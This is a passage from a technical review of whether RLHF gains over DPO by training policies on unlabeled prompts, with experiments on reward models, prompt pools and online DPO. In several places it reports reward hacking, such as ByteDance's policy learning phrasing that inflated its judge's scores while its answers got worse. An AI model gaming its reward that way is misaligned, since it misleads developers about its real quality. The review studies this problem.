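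They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. They trained the implicit and explicit rewards on 1,000 small networks, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward 98.0%. The policy behind the implicit reward produced no valid routes when it generated its own.

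This refutes the claim that an implicit reward can judge only what its policy can write. It doesn't settle how many labels each kind of reward needs, which is the core of Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis. The theorem shows that a suitable policy exists, but not that DPO will find it from a small dataset. The routes also all use the same few tokens, the numbers of the points, so sensitivity to wording should do little harm in this task. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may still help explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO, so they disagree with Swamy and colleagues less than it first appears.

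They also tested two other possible causes. An explicit reward that averaged the representations of all the response's tokens behaved much like the standard one, and an implicit reward without a reference policy behaved much like DPO's. A reward equal to the probability that a language model answers "Yes" when asked whether a response is good scored 71.4% on held-out chat and 61.6% on math and code, close to the explicit reward's results. Generalization seems to depend on whether the reward is read off the finished response or computed by adding up token probabilities.

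### Measurements on unfamiliar prompts since 2025

Newer benchmarks contain more unfamiliar prompts, but they test finished reward models instead of training explicit and implicit rewards on the same labels. About 70% of *RewardBench 2* (2025) consists of previously unseen prompts from people using language models, spread over six domains. *RMGAP* (2026) takes four responses in different styles and builds a prompt to suit each one, so the correct ranking depends on what the user asked for. Four explicit reward models of about 8 billion parameters ranked between 64.7% and 70.0% of its pairs correctly, but these figures include no implicit reward for comparison.

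In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched a large pool of unlabeled prompts, similar to what extended two-stage RLHF starts from, for the cases on which two reward models disagreed most. They then had a stronger judge decide between the two, and found systematic failures. Because the method selects for disagreement, it doesn't measure how common such failures are on ordinary prompts, but reward hacking exploits failures of the same kind.

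Implicit rewards also differ from one another. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how well several variants of DPO rank pairs, including some from two datasets outside their training data. Two variants, one of which adds a supervised fine-tuning loss, lost more accuracy than the others. So a result for standard DPO may not carry over to the versions developers use.

### From better rankings to a better policy

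Ranking accuracy matters here only if it leads to a better policy. Lin and colleagues tested this in one experiment on new prompts. They trained a Gemma-2B policy with DPO on UltraFeedback, then had it write eight responses to each prompt in a different collection. They used a reward to pick the best and worst of the eight, and trained the policy on those pairs with another round of DPO. One version used an explicit reward model and the other used the DPO policy's implicit reward, both learned from the same UltraFeedback labels.

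The measure was the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. The first DPO policy scored 10.1%. After two rounds on the new prompts, the policy reached 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit reward. The prompts and the training method were the same, so the choice of reward accounts for the difference, although the result comes from a single small model. The explicit reward's gain of 3.8 points over the first DPO policy could come from the new prompts, the fresh responses, or both, because every later round used them together and no run gave the policy fresh responses to the old UltraFeedback prompts.

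## Language-model experiments that change the training prompts

Few language-model experiments have the clean design, in which only the policy prompts change while the reward model and the algorithm stay fixed.

### Comparisons that change everything at once

In the earliest comparison, the news test, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did better than PPO, although only PPO had trained on extra unlabeled Reddit posts. Both policies started from the same fine-tuned summarizer, built on the open model GPT-J. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged each policy's summary better than the reference summary in the dataset. At a temperature of 0, a policy always writes its most likely next token, while a temperature of 0.25 allows a little randomness.

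| Test material | Temperature | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0 | 61% | 57% |
| News articles | 0 | 36% | 26% |
| News articles | 0.25 | 31% | 23% |

PPO's deficit at temperature 0 was 4 points on Reddit and 10 on news. If the extra posts had taught PPO to cope with unfamiliar inputs, we would expect a smaller deficit on news, so this counts slightly against the extra prompts. The evidence is weak because the extra posts also came from Reddit and gave PPO no practice on news.

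This PPO setup may also have been weak for reasons unrelated to prompts. In a separate experiment on writing positive film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues gave PPO the true reward, the output of a sentiment classifier, and it still achieved less reward than DPO at the same KL divergence. Errors in a reward model can't explain that result, so the cause was probably the optimizer, and an optimizer with this problem could easily fail to benefit from extra prompts.

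The news test had only one PPO baseline, so it can't show whether the extra prompts helped or hurt. That would have required a third policy, trained with PPO on the labeled posts only. A 20% win rate on news for that policy would suggest that the extra prompts were useful, while a 30% win rate would suggest that they were harmful.

A comparison on dialogue had the opposite result. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simpler alternative to PPO. The team includes all three researchers who ran the toy experiments. An early version of the paper used the 112,000 training records of HH-RLHF, with 20% for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for the policy stage. The records in the last part had human labels, but the policy stage used only their prompts. PPO and ReMax therefore trained on about 45,000 prompts that were not in the reward model's training data and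 that DPO couldn't use without their labels.

GPT-4 then compared the policies' answers to the 805 questions in AlpacaEval. It rated ReMax's answer above DPO's on 606 questions (75%). But it also rated ReMax's answer above PPO's on 64%, although ReMax and PPO used the same reward model and prompts and reached the same average reward-model score, 5.13. So changing the algorithm can change the win rate substantially even when the prompts are the same.

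Response length may partly explain ReMax's lead. On the dialogue data, ReMax's responses were about 35% longer than PPO's and 42% longer than DPO's. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, given a simple instruction, chose long and repetitive summaries more often than people did. ReMax's lead over DPO could come from its new prompts, its newly generated responses, the algorithm or the judge's bias toward longer responses.

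### A policy trained on prompts alone

The ReMax team also trained a policy with a reward model from elsewhere and a set of prompts that had no preference labels at all. This is the purest use of the ability that standard DPO lacks. For each prompt $x$, the policy writes one response $y$ by random sampling and a second response $\bar y$ by taking the most likely token at every step. The reward model scores both. The update to the policy's weights then follows

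$$\big(r_\phi(x,y) - r_\phi(x,\bar y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

which makes $y$ more likely if it scored higher than $\bar y$ and less likely if it scored lower.

The subtraction reduces noise and is especially convenient for unlabeled prompts. Because the reward model learned from comparisons, the overall level of its scores on a new prompt is arbitrary. It might score every answer to one tax question around 8 and every answer to another around −3. Without the subtraction, training would raise the probability of whatever the policy wrote for the first question and lower the probability of whatever it wrote for the second. These effects average out over many samples, but they make training erratic in the meantime. Subtracting the score of $\bar y$ cancels the arbitrary level and leaves a difference between two responses to the same prompt, which is what the reward model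 learned to estimate.

According to the *Model Card for Mistral-7B-ReMax-v0.1*, the training data were 10,000 prompts from the lmsys-chat-1m collection and none of its responses. The scores came from UltraRM-13b, a public reward model. It expects a different conversation format from the policy's, so the developers had to convert each exchange before scoring it. The resulting policy won 94.78% of its AlpacaEval comparisons and scored 7.739 out of 10 on MT-bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. The ReMax team described this as a new record for open models with 7 billion parameters. (The AlpacaEval figure comes from an older version of the test with a much weaker opponent than GPT-4, so it isn't comparable with the win rates of 10% to 14% in the experiment by Lin and colleagues.)

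The run shows that training on prompts alone is practical, but not that the prompts had to be new. Testing that would require a second run with the same algorithm and UltraRM, but with 10,000 prompts from UltraRM's own training data. If the two policies scored about the same, the benefit would come from the reward model rather than from using new prompts. UltraRM is also almost twice the policy's size, so it may well have contributed knowledge that the policy couldn't have learned from the same labels.

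### Choosing prompts to match the test

Ivison and colleagues came closer to the clean design by keeping the reward model and PPO fixed and changing the prompts used to train a 13-billion-parameter policy. Their usual policy prompts came from UltraFeedback, which also supplied the labels for the reward model.

In their first experiment, they tried to improve one skill, solving grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark (GSM for short). They took the policy prompts from the benchmark's training set and scored the policy's solutions with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Accuracy on the test problems rose from 46% to 62%.

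This is the largest benefit in any of these experiments, but switching to math prompts probably accounts for only part of the 16 points. The 46% appears to be the accuracy of the starting policy, before any preference training, and PPO on general prompts would probably have raised it somewhat too.

The training prompts also matched the test about as closely as they could without repeating it. A developer who knows exactly what a policy will face can match prompts this closely, but a general chatbot gets questions of every kind. Math problems like these come with known answers, so a developer could skip the reward model and reward correct solutions directly. Scoring responses to unlabeled prompts matters most for tasks without such a check, like giving advice, and accuracy on GSM is weak evidence about those tasks.

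The benefit disappeared with a weaker reward model. When Ivison and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, the policy did worse when trained on prompts from other sources than on UltraFeedback's own. This is fairly direct evidence that the second premise, that the reward model is accurate enough, can fail in practice. It also fits Razin and colleagues' finding that explicit reward models trained on a little chat data were barely better than guessing on some math tests.

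One possible cause is that reward models' scores depend too little on the prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) kept a pair of responses and replaced the prompt with an unrelated one. The gap between the two responses' scores stayed close to its original value, even for reward models with excellent benchmark results.

The training loss does little to prevent this. It only compares responses to the same prompt, and most responses appear with just one prompt. Suppose that in every labeled pair the better response is the one with clearly numbered steps. A network that scores responses only on whether they have numbered steps, regardless of the prompt, will fit all the labels. On a math problem, it will also score a wrong solution with numbered steps above a correct one without them. A policy trained on math problems with these scores will learn to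 number its steps, whether or not its solutions are right. This could explain why the smaller reward model failed, although the swapped-prompt experiment doesn't establish that small reward models have this problem more than large ones.

In their second experiment, Ivison and colleagues built a mixed pool with more reasoning prompts than UltraFeedback but the same total size, 60,908 prompts. They trained policies on each pool with four reward models, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. With all four reward models, the average score across all benchmarks was lower for the mixed pool.

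At least for this setup, the experiment rules out a large general benefit from more varied prompts, but the drops don't show that the mix did much harm. Ivison and colleagues describe the effect on overall performance as limited or absent. If the choice of pool made no real difference and the four results were independent, all four would still fall one time in sixteen. The results also aren't fully independent, because the policies took the same tests.

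Both pools had 60,908 prompts, so the experiment changed the kind of prompt but not the number. Each added reasoning prompt replaced a general one. This resembles the two-prompt example with brief and detailed answers, in which the policy did best when its training prompts matched what users send. UltraFeedback may have been closer to the benchmarks as a group. A developer with extra unlabeled prompts could add them without removing any of the old ones.

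Nathan Lambert, who worked on the project, summarized the gains for the 13-billion-parameter policy in *RLHF roundup*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects. Better preference data added 2.9 points to the average score, and switching from DPO to PPO added another 1.2. After that, neither a bigger reward model nor more reasoning prompts reliably improved the results. He also complained that the PPO policies were too wordy despite high AlpacaEval scores, so the benchmarks may have missed some of what changed.

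### Adding more prompts of the same kind

Swamy and colleagues changed the number of prompts in experiments on summarizing Reddit posts. They used Pythia models, a family of small open models, for both the policies and the reward models. In their version of online DPO, the policy writes 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranks them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries become a new training pair. The policy writes all its summaries before this training begins, instead of producing new ones as it changes.

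In the basic version, the posts came from the preference dataset, which has 92,900 comparisons. For the larger version, Swamy and colleagues added the posts from the supervised fine-tuning set, which has 117,000 examples. They describe this as nearly tripling the data, though the sizes given work out to a factor of about 2.3. The policy generated summaries of the added posts, and the same reward model ranked them. GPT-4o judged the final policies on 600 test posts. The win rate, averaged over three training seeds, was barely higher than in the basic version.

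The larger run probably also used more computation, since it took more than twice as many gradient steps if it too made a single pass through its data. Neither the extra posts nor the extra training made a visible difference.

The result is evidence against the idea behind the Sudoku example, that redundant training data make a good policy easier to find. At least for this task, it is also evidence against the suggestion that policies need to train on more prompts to use the information in the reward model.

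But extra prompts had little chance to help in this task, because all the posts came from Reddit and the labeled ones already covered the task well. The formula in the worked example of the error bounds gives a rough idea of the benefit to expect. With the same $L$ of 20, going from 92,900 prompts to 209,900 lowers the bound on the optimality gap by only 0.007, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. With 600 test posts, the sampling error of a single win rate is about 2 percentage points, so the experiment would not detect a benefit that small.

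The added posts weren't new to the policy either. They count as unlabeled prompts because they had no preference labels, but supervised fine-tuning had already trained the policy's starting model on a human-written summary of each one. Prompts that a policy has never seen might give it more to learn.

Fresh responses did help in the same setup. Swamy and colleagues gave a policy that had finished standard DPO a round of online DPO on the labeled posts, using a reward model trained on the same comparisons. The win rate rose without any new prompts or human labels. A second pass of standard DPO with the same number of gradient steps didn't do as well. GPT-4o's preferences don't seem to fully explain the gain, because the policy also improved on a measure that combines its fit to the human labels with its distance from the reference policy.

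They also checked whether the reward model benefited from the variety of its training data, since the human comparisons involve summaries from many models. They built a narrower dataset in which the fine-tuned starting model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online DPO again improved the policy that standard DPO had produced.

On Reddit summaries, the policy could learn more from a reward model about posts already used in training, but adding other posts contributed almost nothing. Plain two-stage RLHF therefore seems to capture nearly all of the potential benefit of the extended version here.

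The result might be different with fewer labels. The neural toy task, where the unlabeled prompts helped a lot, had only 50. Swamy and colleagues ran DPO and online DPO on progressively smaller fractions of the preference dataset, but the policy prompts shrank along with the labels. A useful follow-up would keep a small fraction of the labels, say 5%, and compare online DPO with only the labeled posts as prompts to online DPO with all 200,000 or so. That setup is much closer to the situation in which a developer would want unlabeled prompts.

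### The experiments side by side

The table lists what differed between the runs in each comparison. It leaves out the policy trained on lmsys-chat-1m prompts, which had no matching run on labeled prompts.

| Experiment | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, news summaries | Algorithm, responses and number of prompts | PPO with extra prompts 8 to 10 points behind DPO |
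| ReMax, dialogue | Algorithm, responses and prompts | ReMax preferred to DPO on 75% of questions |
| Ivison and colleagues, math | Kind of prompt | 62% accuracy with the 70B reward model, up from 46% before training; no benefit with the 13B one |
| Ivison and colleagues, all benchmarks | Kind of prompt, with the number fixed | Slightly lower average with all four reward models |
| Swamy and colleagues, added posts | Number of prompts, all from Reddit | Almost no change in win rate |
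| Swamy and colleagues, second round | Responses only | Higher win rate than more standard DPO |

New prompts were clearly associated with a better policy only in the math experiment, where the reward model was more than five times the size of the policy. With Ivison and colleagues' smaller reward model, which was the same size as the policy, prompts outside the reward model's training data gave no benefit. Swamy and colleagues started the reward model and the policy from the same model and saw almost no benefit from new prompts. The math prompts may therefore have helped mainly by passing on what a larger network had learned in pretraining, rather than through better generalization from the preference labels. A larger reward model isn't enough by itself, though, since the mixed pool didn't help with the 70-billion-parameter reward models either. Training the 13-billion-parameter policy on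 the same math prompts with reward models of several sizes, all fitted to the same labels, would help separate the two explanations.

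## Large training runs: when more prompts stop helping

Ivison and colleagues compared pools of about 61,000 prompts and saw no general benefit from adding reasoning prompts. Commercial developers can try far larger pools. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when ByteDance increased its policy prompts from one million to six million.

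### Five million extra prompts at ByteDance

The original million prompts came from public sources and human annotators. The team added five million more, mostly from open sources, on math, coding, instruction following and creative writing. They then trained a policy of about 25 billion parameters on the combined pool with PPO. Its average score on the company's tests was 37.7, the same as with the original million. Coding, logical reasoning and knowledge improved by less than a point each, while the score on out-of-distribution tasks fell from 40.5 to 39.0. Overall performance peaked at around 3,500 training steps and then declined.

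The lack of improvement isn't very surprising. By the formula in the earlier worked example, going from one million prompts to six million lowers the bound on the optimality gap by less than 0.004, and adding prompts can't lower it past the floor set by reward error. The policy also may not have been trained on most of the new prompts. At 512 prompts per step, for instance, 3,500 steps would cover only 1.8 million prompts.

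The decline needs another explanation, since in those bounds extra prompts are at worst useless. Shen and colleagues blame reward hacking. Their rewards came from a mixture of sources, which helps to locate the problem:

- For coding and some other tasks, a *verifier* checks the response directly, for example by running the program.
- For other reasoning tasks, a *generative reward model*, a language model trained to compare responses, compares the policy's response with the correct answer.
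- Creative writing and other open-ended tasks have no correct answer. The team used best-of-N with an ordinary reward model to pick one of the starting model's responses, and the generative reward model compared the policy's response with that one.

On tasks with verifiers, test scores rose throughout training. On tasks where the reward model had correct answers to compare against, scores rose until about step 2,800. On open-ended tasks, scores rose only until about step 2,100 and then fell.

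A score of 0.5 from the generative reward model means the policy's response is as good as the reference answer. About 90% of the new prompts scored higher than that. Some of this could be real progress, because RLHF is supposed to improve on the starting model's best attempts. But when the team read the high-scoring responses, they found that a substantial portion were worse than the references. The policy had learned patterns of phrasing that inflated the score. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

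This complicates the case for using unlabeled prompts. The extra prompts were safest where the developers had a verifier or a correct answer, and a correct answer is itself a kind of label. On open-ended prompts, which most need a learned reward, the policy learned to exploit that reward.

### Keeping the lowest-scoring tenth

To fix this, Shen and colleagues ranked the new prompts by reward score within each subject, kept the lowest 10%, and added those to the original million. They reasoned that on low-scoring prompts, the policy can still improve and has not yet learned to exploit the reward model's errors. They also changed the order of training, starting with coding prompts, then adding math, and later everything else.

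The table shows average test scores. The larger policy has about 150 billion parameters, and its scores come from a harder version of the tests, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Policy prompts | Smaller policy | Larger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Original million | 37.7 | 34.0 |
| Original million and all new prompts | 37.7 | – |
| Original million and lowest-scoring tenth of new prompts | – | 35.1 |
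| The same selection, with coding and math first | 38.8 | 35.4 |

For the larger policy, the selected prompts account for 1.1 points of the improvement and the new order for another 0.3. Human evaluators also scored the combined method higher than the baseline, 67.6 to 64.4, but they didn't rate the two changes separately.

The 1.1-point gain comes from a comparison close to the clean design. Only the prompts changed, while the reward system and the algorithm stayed the same, and the team picked each policy's best checkpoint from its first 4,000 steps. So new prompts can help even a very large policy, though the benefit was uneven. Science and math scores rose from 28.0 to 30.8, while instruction following slipped from 36.3 to 35.9.

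The experiments don't include a run with a random tenth of the new prompts, so it's hard to tell whether the low scores mattered or whether any small addition would have worked. Performance was worse when the team kept the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% than when it kept 10%. That fits the team's explanation, but it also fits the simpler idea that a little new data helped and a lot diluted the original set.

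The filter had removed math and logic prompts whose responses differed only slightly, along with creative-writing and role-play prompts whose responses differed a lot. Restoring the math and logic prompts helped slightly, so the team concluded that the creative-writing and role-play prompts had been harmful.

Training on too few prompts also causes problems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a policy against an AI judge on a random fifth of the usual prompts. Its training reward rose faster than with the full set, but its reward and accuracy on held-out prompts were lower. Because the subset was random, the number of prompts changed but not their kind, so this is fairly good evidence that more prompts help when the policy would otherwise overfit. ByteDance's policy already had a million prompts, probably far more than it needed to avoid this overfitting.

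### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Extra prompts can also fail more quietly than through reward hacking, by giving the policy almost nothing to learn from. In work separate from the study of implicit rewards, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to the *reward variance*. For a prompt $x$ it is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y')\big)^2\Big],$$

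where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses from the policy. The variance is small when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have a variance close to zero.

For example, two prompts, A and B, might each have two possible responses, one with a true reward 0.8 higher than the other's. The reward model scores the responses to A at 0.9 and 0.1, and the responses to B at 0.51 and 0.50. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 100%.

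Let the policy choose the better response with probability $p = \sigma(w)$, with a separate weight $w$ for each prompt that starts at zero. If the scores are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the expected score changes with the weight at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dw}\big[p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_2\big] = p(1-p)(r_1-r_2).$$

At the start this is 0.2 for A and 0.0025 for B. With a learning rate of 1 and no KL penalty, the policy needs 17 steps to choose the better response to A 90% of the time, and about 1,330 steps to do the same for B. With a KL penalty at InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, even the optimal policy would choose the better response to B only 62% of the time.

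The policy can cause the same problem. If it produces the better response to A in only one of a thousand samples, the rate for A falls from 0.2 to 0.0008, even though the scores haven't changed. A reward model that works well for one policy can therefore be nearly useless for another.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models. If $v$ is the average variance over the policy prompts at the start of training, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order $v^{-1/3}$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times as long. For a simpler class of policies, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if the inaccurate model scores one good response far above the rest.

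Experiments on Pythia-2.8B used an existing reward model as the true reward. One of the reward models tested kept the true ranking but made the scores closer together, which gave it perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. Training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with ordinary reward models, whose accuracy on the policy's own responses was only 59% to 66% but whose variance was 0.31 to 0.63. With longer training, the ordinary models lost this advantage, because the true reward leveled off sooner with them and could fall because of reward hacking.

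In this experiment, four fifths of the UltraFeedback data went to the reward models and the remaining fifth supplied the policy prompts, so the policy trained on prompts that the reward models had not seen. After as many as six passes over those prompts, the policy earned nearly the same rewards on unseen test prompts as on its training prompts. If a policy already does nearly as well on prompts it has never seen, more prompts from the same source can't improve it much.

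Low reward variance may have contributed to ByteDance's result. On open-ended tasks, the generative reward model hardly distinguished between responses that differed by only a few edits, while the verifiers did distinguish between such responses. High scores also leave less room for variance. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and average $m$, their variance can't exceed $m(1-m)$, which is 0.25 when $m$ is 0.5 and less than 0.05 when $m$ is 0.95. But a weak signal would make scores level off, not fall, so low variance can't fully explain the decline.

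Developers increasingly filter prompts by how much the rewards for their responses vary. Gholipour (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, lists several methods that use reward variance to decide which prompts should get more computation. *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for text, images and video whose developers sampled four responses to each prompt and dropped the prompt if all four earned the same reward. This removed 74% of the math prompts and between 44% and 70% of the prompts in three other categories, saving an estimated 2,700 GPU-hours.

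Rescaling the scores seems like an easier fix, but it can magnify the reward model's mistakes along with real differences. GRPO, a common alternative to PPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the average of their scores and usually divides by their standard deviation. Dividing would make the gap on prompt B look as large as the gap on prompt A, even though a gap of 0.01 is probably smaller than the reward model's error.

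In *Rufus-Air*, an openly documented training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) encountered this while training a search agent with a noisy AI judge. During training, the success rate on held-out questions rose from 55.8% to 64.8% without the division and from 49.7% to 58.7% with it.

A judge's accuracy was also a poor predictor of policy quality in a larger study of creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of several sizes on the same kind of labels, then used online DPO to train policies on writing prompts chosen to exclude the labeled ones. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test set, but judges that answered directly produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons.

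They also found that judges larger than the policy could train it better than judges of its own size. This supports the suspicion, raised by the math experiment of Ivison and colleagues, that unlabeled prompts help partly by transferring knowledge from a larger network to the policy. The evidence is limited because no run used only labeled prompts, and another language model from the same family as the judges measured quality.

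### Training without new human labels

Some recent recipes rely heavily on prompts without human labels. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 1.25 million such prompts, none of which overlapped with the 150,000 human-ranked examples used to train its reward model, POLAR.

POLAR scores a response by how closely it matches the behavior represented by a reference answer, which it needs for each prompt. Before training on any human rankings, its 7-billion-parameter version trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of model-written text to tell whether two responses came from the same model. The reference answers came from strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the prompts had no human labels but did come with information from other AI systems.

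The table shows results for a policy that started from InternLM3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The three reward models each have 7 billion parameters and learned from the same human rankings.

| Training on the 1.25 million prompts | Average over 20 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers | 56.4 |
| PPO with an ordinary reward model | 59.7 |
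| PPO with POLAR, minus its pretraining | 60.8 |
| PPO with full POLAR | 63.2 |

The run with the ordinary reward model is the closest to extended two-stage RLHF. It used about eight times as many policy prompts as ranked examples and gained 3.2 points. Replacing the reward model with POLAR roughly doubled the gain on the same prompts.

With an older public reward model, InternLM2-Reward-7B, the same prompts did not improve a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on average, and they lowered a Llama policy's coding score from 70.7 to 59.2. Ivison and colleagues had also found that prompts from new sources didn't help when the reward model was weak.

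The final stage of Rufus-Air is more modest. Chang and colleagues started from an open model with 106 billion parameters. For RLHF, they used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF and an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. They used HH-RLHF's responses and labels to analyze and filter the data, but not to train the policy.

The team chose the prompts partly by trial and error. Training on all of HH-RLHF damaged coding and instruction following, so they removed records with empty or broken responses. Prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, were hard to score reliably with the reward model, and the policy got worse at science and instruction following. The team also excluded instruction-following and agentic prompts, because the reward model couldn't accurately score whether a response met complicated requirements. In effect, they tested the premise that the reward model is accurate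 enough for each type of prompt, and kept only the types that passed.

This stage raised the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a test with open-ended questions, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The released model came from iteration 29. If each iteration used 256 prompts, as in two of the earlier stages, training up to that point used about 7,400 prompts, or a tenth of those available, so more prompts of the same kind would have made little difference.

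Neither project trained a DPO policy on the labels used to train its reward model, so neither result measures how much RLHF gains from prompts that DPO can't use. DPO on POLAR's 150,000 human-ranked examples might also have reached 59.7. Separating the effect of new prompts from that of fresh responses would also require a PPO run on only the prompts from those examples.

DPO could even have trained Rufus-Air on the same prompts, since HH-RLHF comes with labels. Chang and colleagues chose reinforcement learning because they wanted rewards for the policy's own responses, which is a reason to use fresh responses but not a reason to use new prompts.

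ByteDance compared PPO runs with different prompts, but it didn't run DPO, and its baseline wasn't restricted to labeled prompts. Its 1.1-point gain came from adding roughly half a million selected prompts when the policy already had a million. A developer with 1,000 labeled prompts could gain much more from adding prompts, or could gain nothing if its reward model is too weak.

### Limiting exposure to learned rewards

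Several developers now limit how long a policy trains against a learned reward, regardless of how many prompts they have. The last reinforcement-learning stage in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) ran for 1,700 steps but used general prompts with preference-based rewards only in the final 400, because the team had found that more steps with those rewards could lead to reward hacking. If this stage used 32 prompts per step, as an earlier one did, the policy saw at most 12,800 unlabeled general prompts. That is far fewer than the 66,000 pairs, all labeled by another DeepSeek model, used to train the helpfulness reward model.

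Amazon put RLHF last in Rufus-Air for the same reason, after the stages with more reliable rewards. NVIDIA used a similar order in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), where RLHF came after training on tasks that a program can check.

NVIDIA also makes little use of the freedom to choose new prompts. According to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the prompts used to train the policy in RLHF came from a synthetic safety set, HelpSteer3, and part of a public collection of chatbot comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists the same three sources for the training data of NVIDIA's generative reward model.

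## Can direct methods use unlabeled prompts too?

The labels DPO needs don't have to come from people. Anything that can score responses can supply them, including a reward model or the DPO policy itself. If these labels are good enough, any method with a scorer can use unlabeled prompts, not just two-stage RLHF.

Researchers have tried several ways to use unlabeled prompts in direct methods. A separate reward model can rank new responses for DPO, the policy can rank its own responses, or a scorer can set training targets for existing responses.

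### Ranking fresh responses with a reward model

The method that Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) introduced in *D2PO* alternates between training the policy and updating a reward model. After initial training on labeled pairs, it works like this:

1. The policy writes two responses to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores them. The higher-scoring response becomes $y_w$ and the other becomes $y_l$.
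3. The policy takes a DPO step on the pair.
4. Every so often, annotators label a few recent pairs, usually those with the closest scores. Both the reward model and the policy train on these labels.

Apart from the occasional labeling, all of this works on prompts that have no human labels.

Without that labeling, the method is online DPO with a fixed reward model, which keeps everything in two-stage RLHF except PPO. So if online DPO makes good use of unlabeled prompts, that counts in favor of explicit reward models.

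A larger difference in scores produces a larger PPO update, whereas DPO uses only the order of the scores. At the start of training, when the policy matches the reference policy, the DPO loss gives every pair the same weight, whether the scores are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.50. This should help when the scores are close together, the problem that Razin and colleagues identified. But it also trains the policy on near-ties that the reward model may well have ranked wrongly. Sampling many responses and keeping only the highest- and lowest-scoring makes near-ties less common.

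Singhal and colleagues compared DPO, PPO and online DPO on four toy tasks with known rewards. In one task, the policy had to fit as many different nouns as possible into 50 tokens. Every method had 50,000 labeled pairs, and the reward models stayed fixed.

| Method | Different nouns | Target words | Likelihood under a larger model | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
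| PPO | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| Online DPO | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

Online DPO did best on all four. The policies had only 1.3 billion parameters for arithmetic and 125 million for the rest, and PPO is hard to tune, so this is weak evidence that online DPO is better in general. But it shows that a policy can benefit from a reward model without PPO.

The fixed reward models also got worse at judging the policy's responses as training went on. On some tasks their accuracy on the latest responses fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. D2PO's occasional new labels largely prevented this. A developer with plenty of unlabeled prompts may therefore still need to collect a few new labels during training to keep the scores useful.

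In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on a realistic task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. An existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses. For DPO, they paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one, and varied how often they replaced the policy generating the responses with its latest version. The table shows scores with an older version of GPT-4 as the judge.

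| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO, all responses from the starting model | 53.2% | 39.4 |
| DPO, response writer updated every 10 steps | 81.6% | 61.1 |
| DPO, response writer updated every 5 steps | 78.7% | 58.5 |
| Online DPO, response writer updated every step | 83.1% | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 59.1 |

GRPO uses the scores directly, so the last row is a form of RLHF with the same prompts and reward model. Online DPO was at least as good in this comparison. But with GPT-4o as the judge, GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard, 54.3 to 50.4, so neither method is clearly better overall.

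Even the offline run used prompts without human preference labels. A reward model ranked the starting model's responses, and training on those rankings with the ordinary DPO loss nearly doubled the AlpacaEval win rate. Some of that improvement probably came from what the reward model, Athene-RM-8B, had learned from other people's comparisons.

Fresh responses then added roughly another 30 points without any new prompts. Since 32 steps covered all the prompts, a full run of 1,500 steps would have gone through them about 47 times. Lanchantin and colleagues didn't vary the number of prompts, but Swamy and colleagues did in their online DPO experiments, and changing it made almost no difference.

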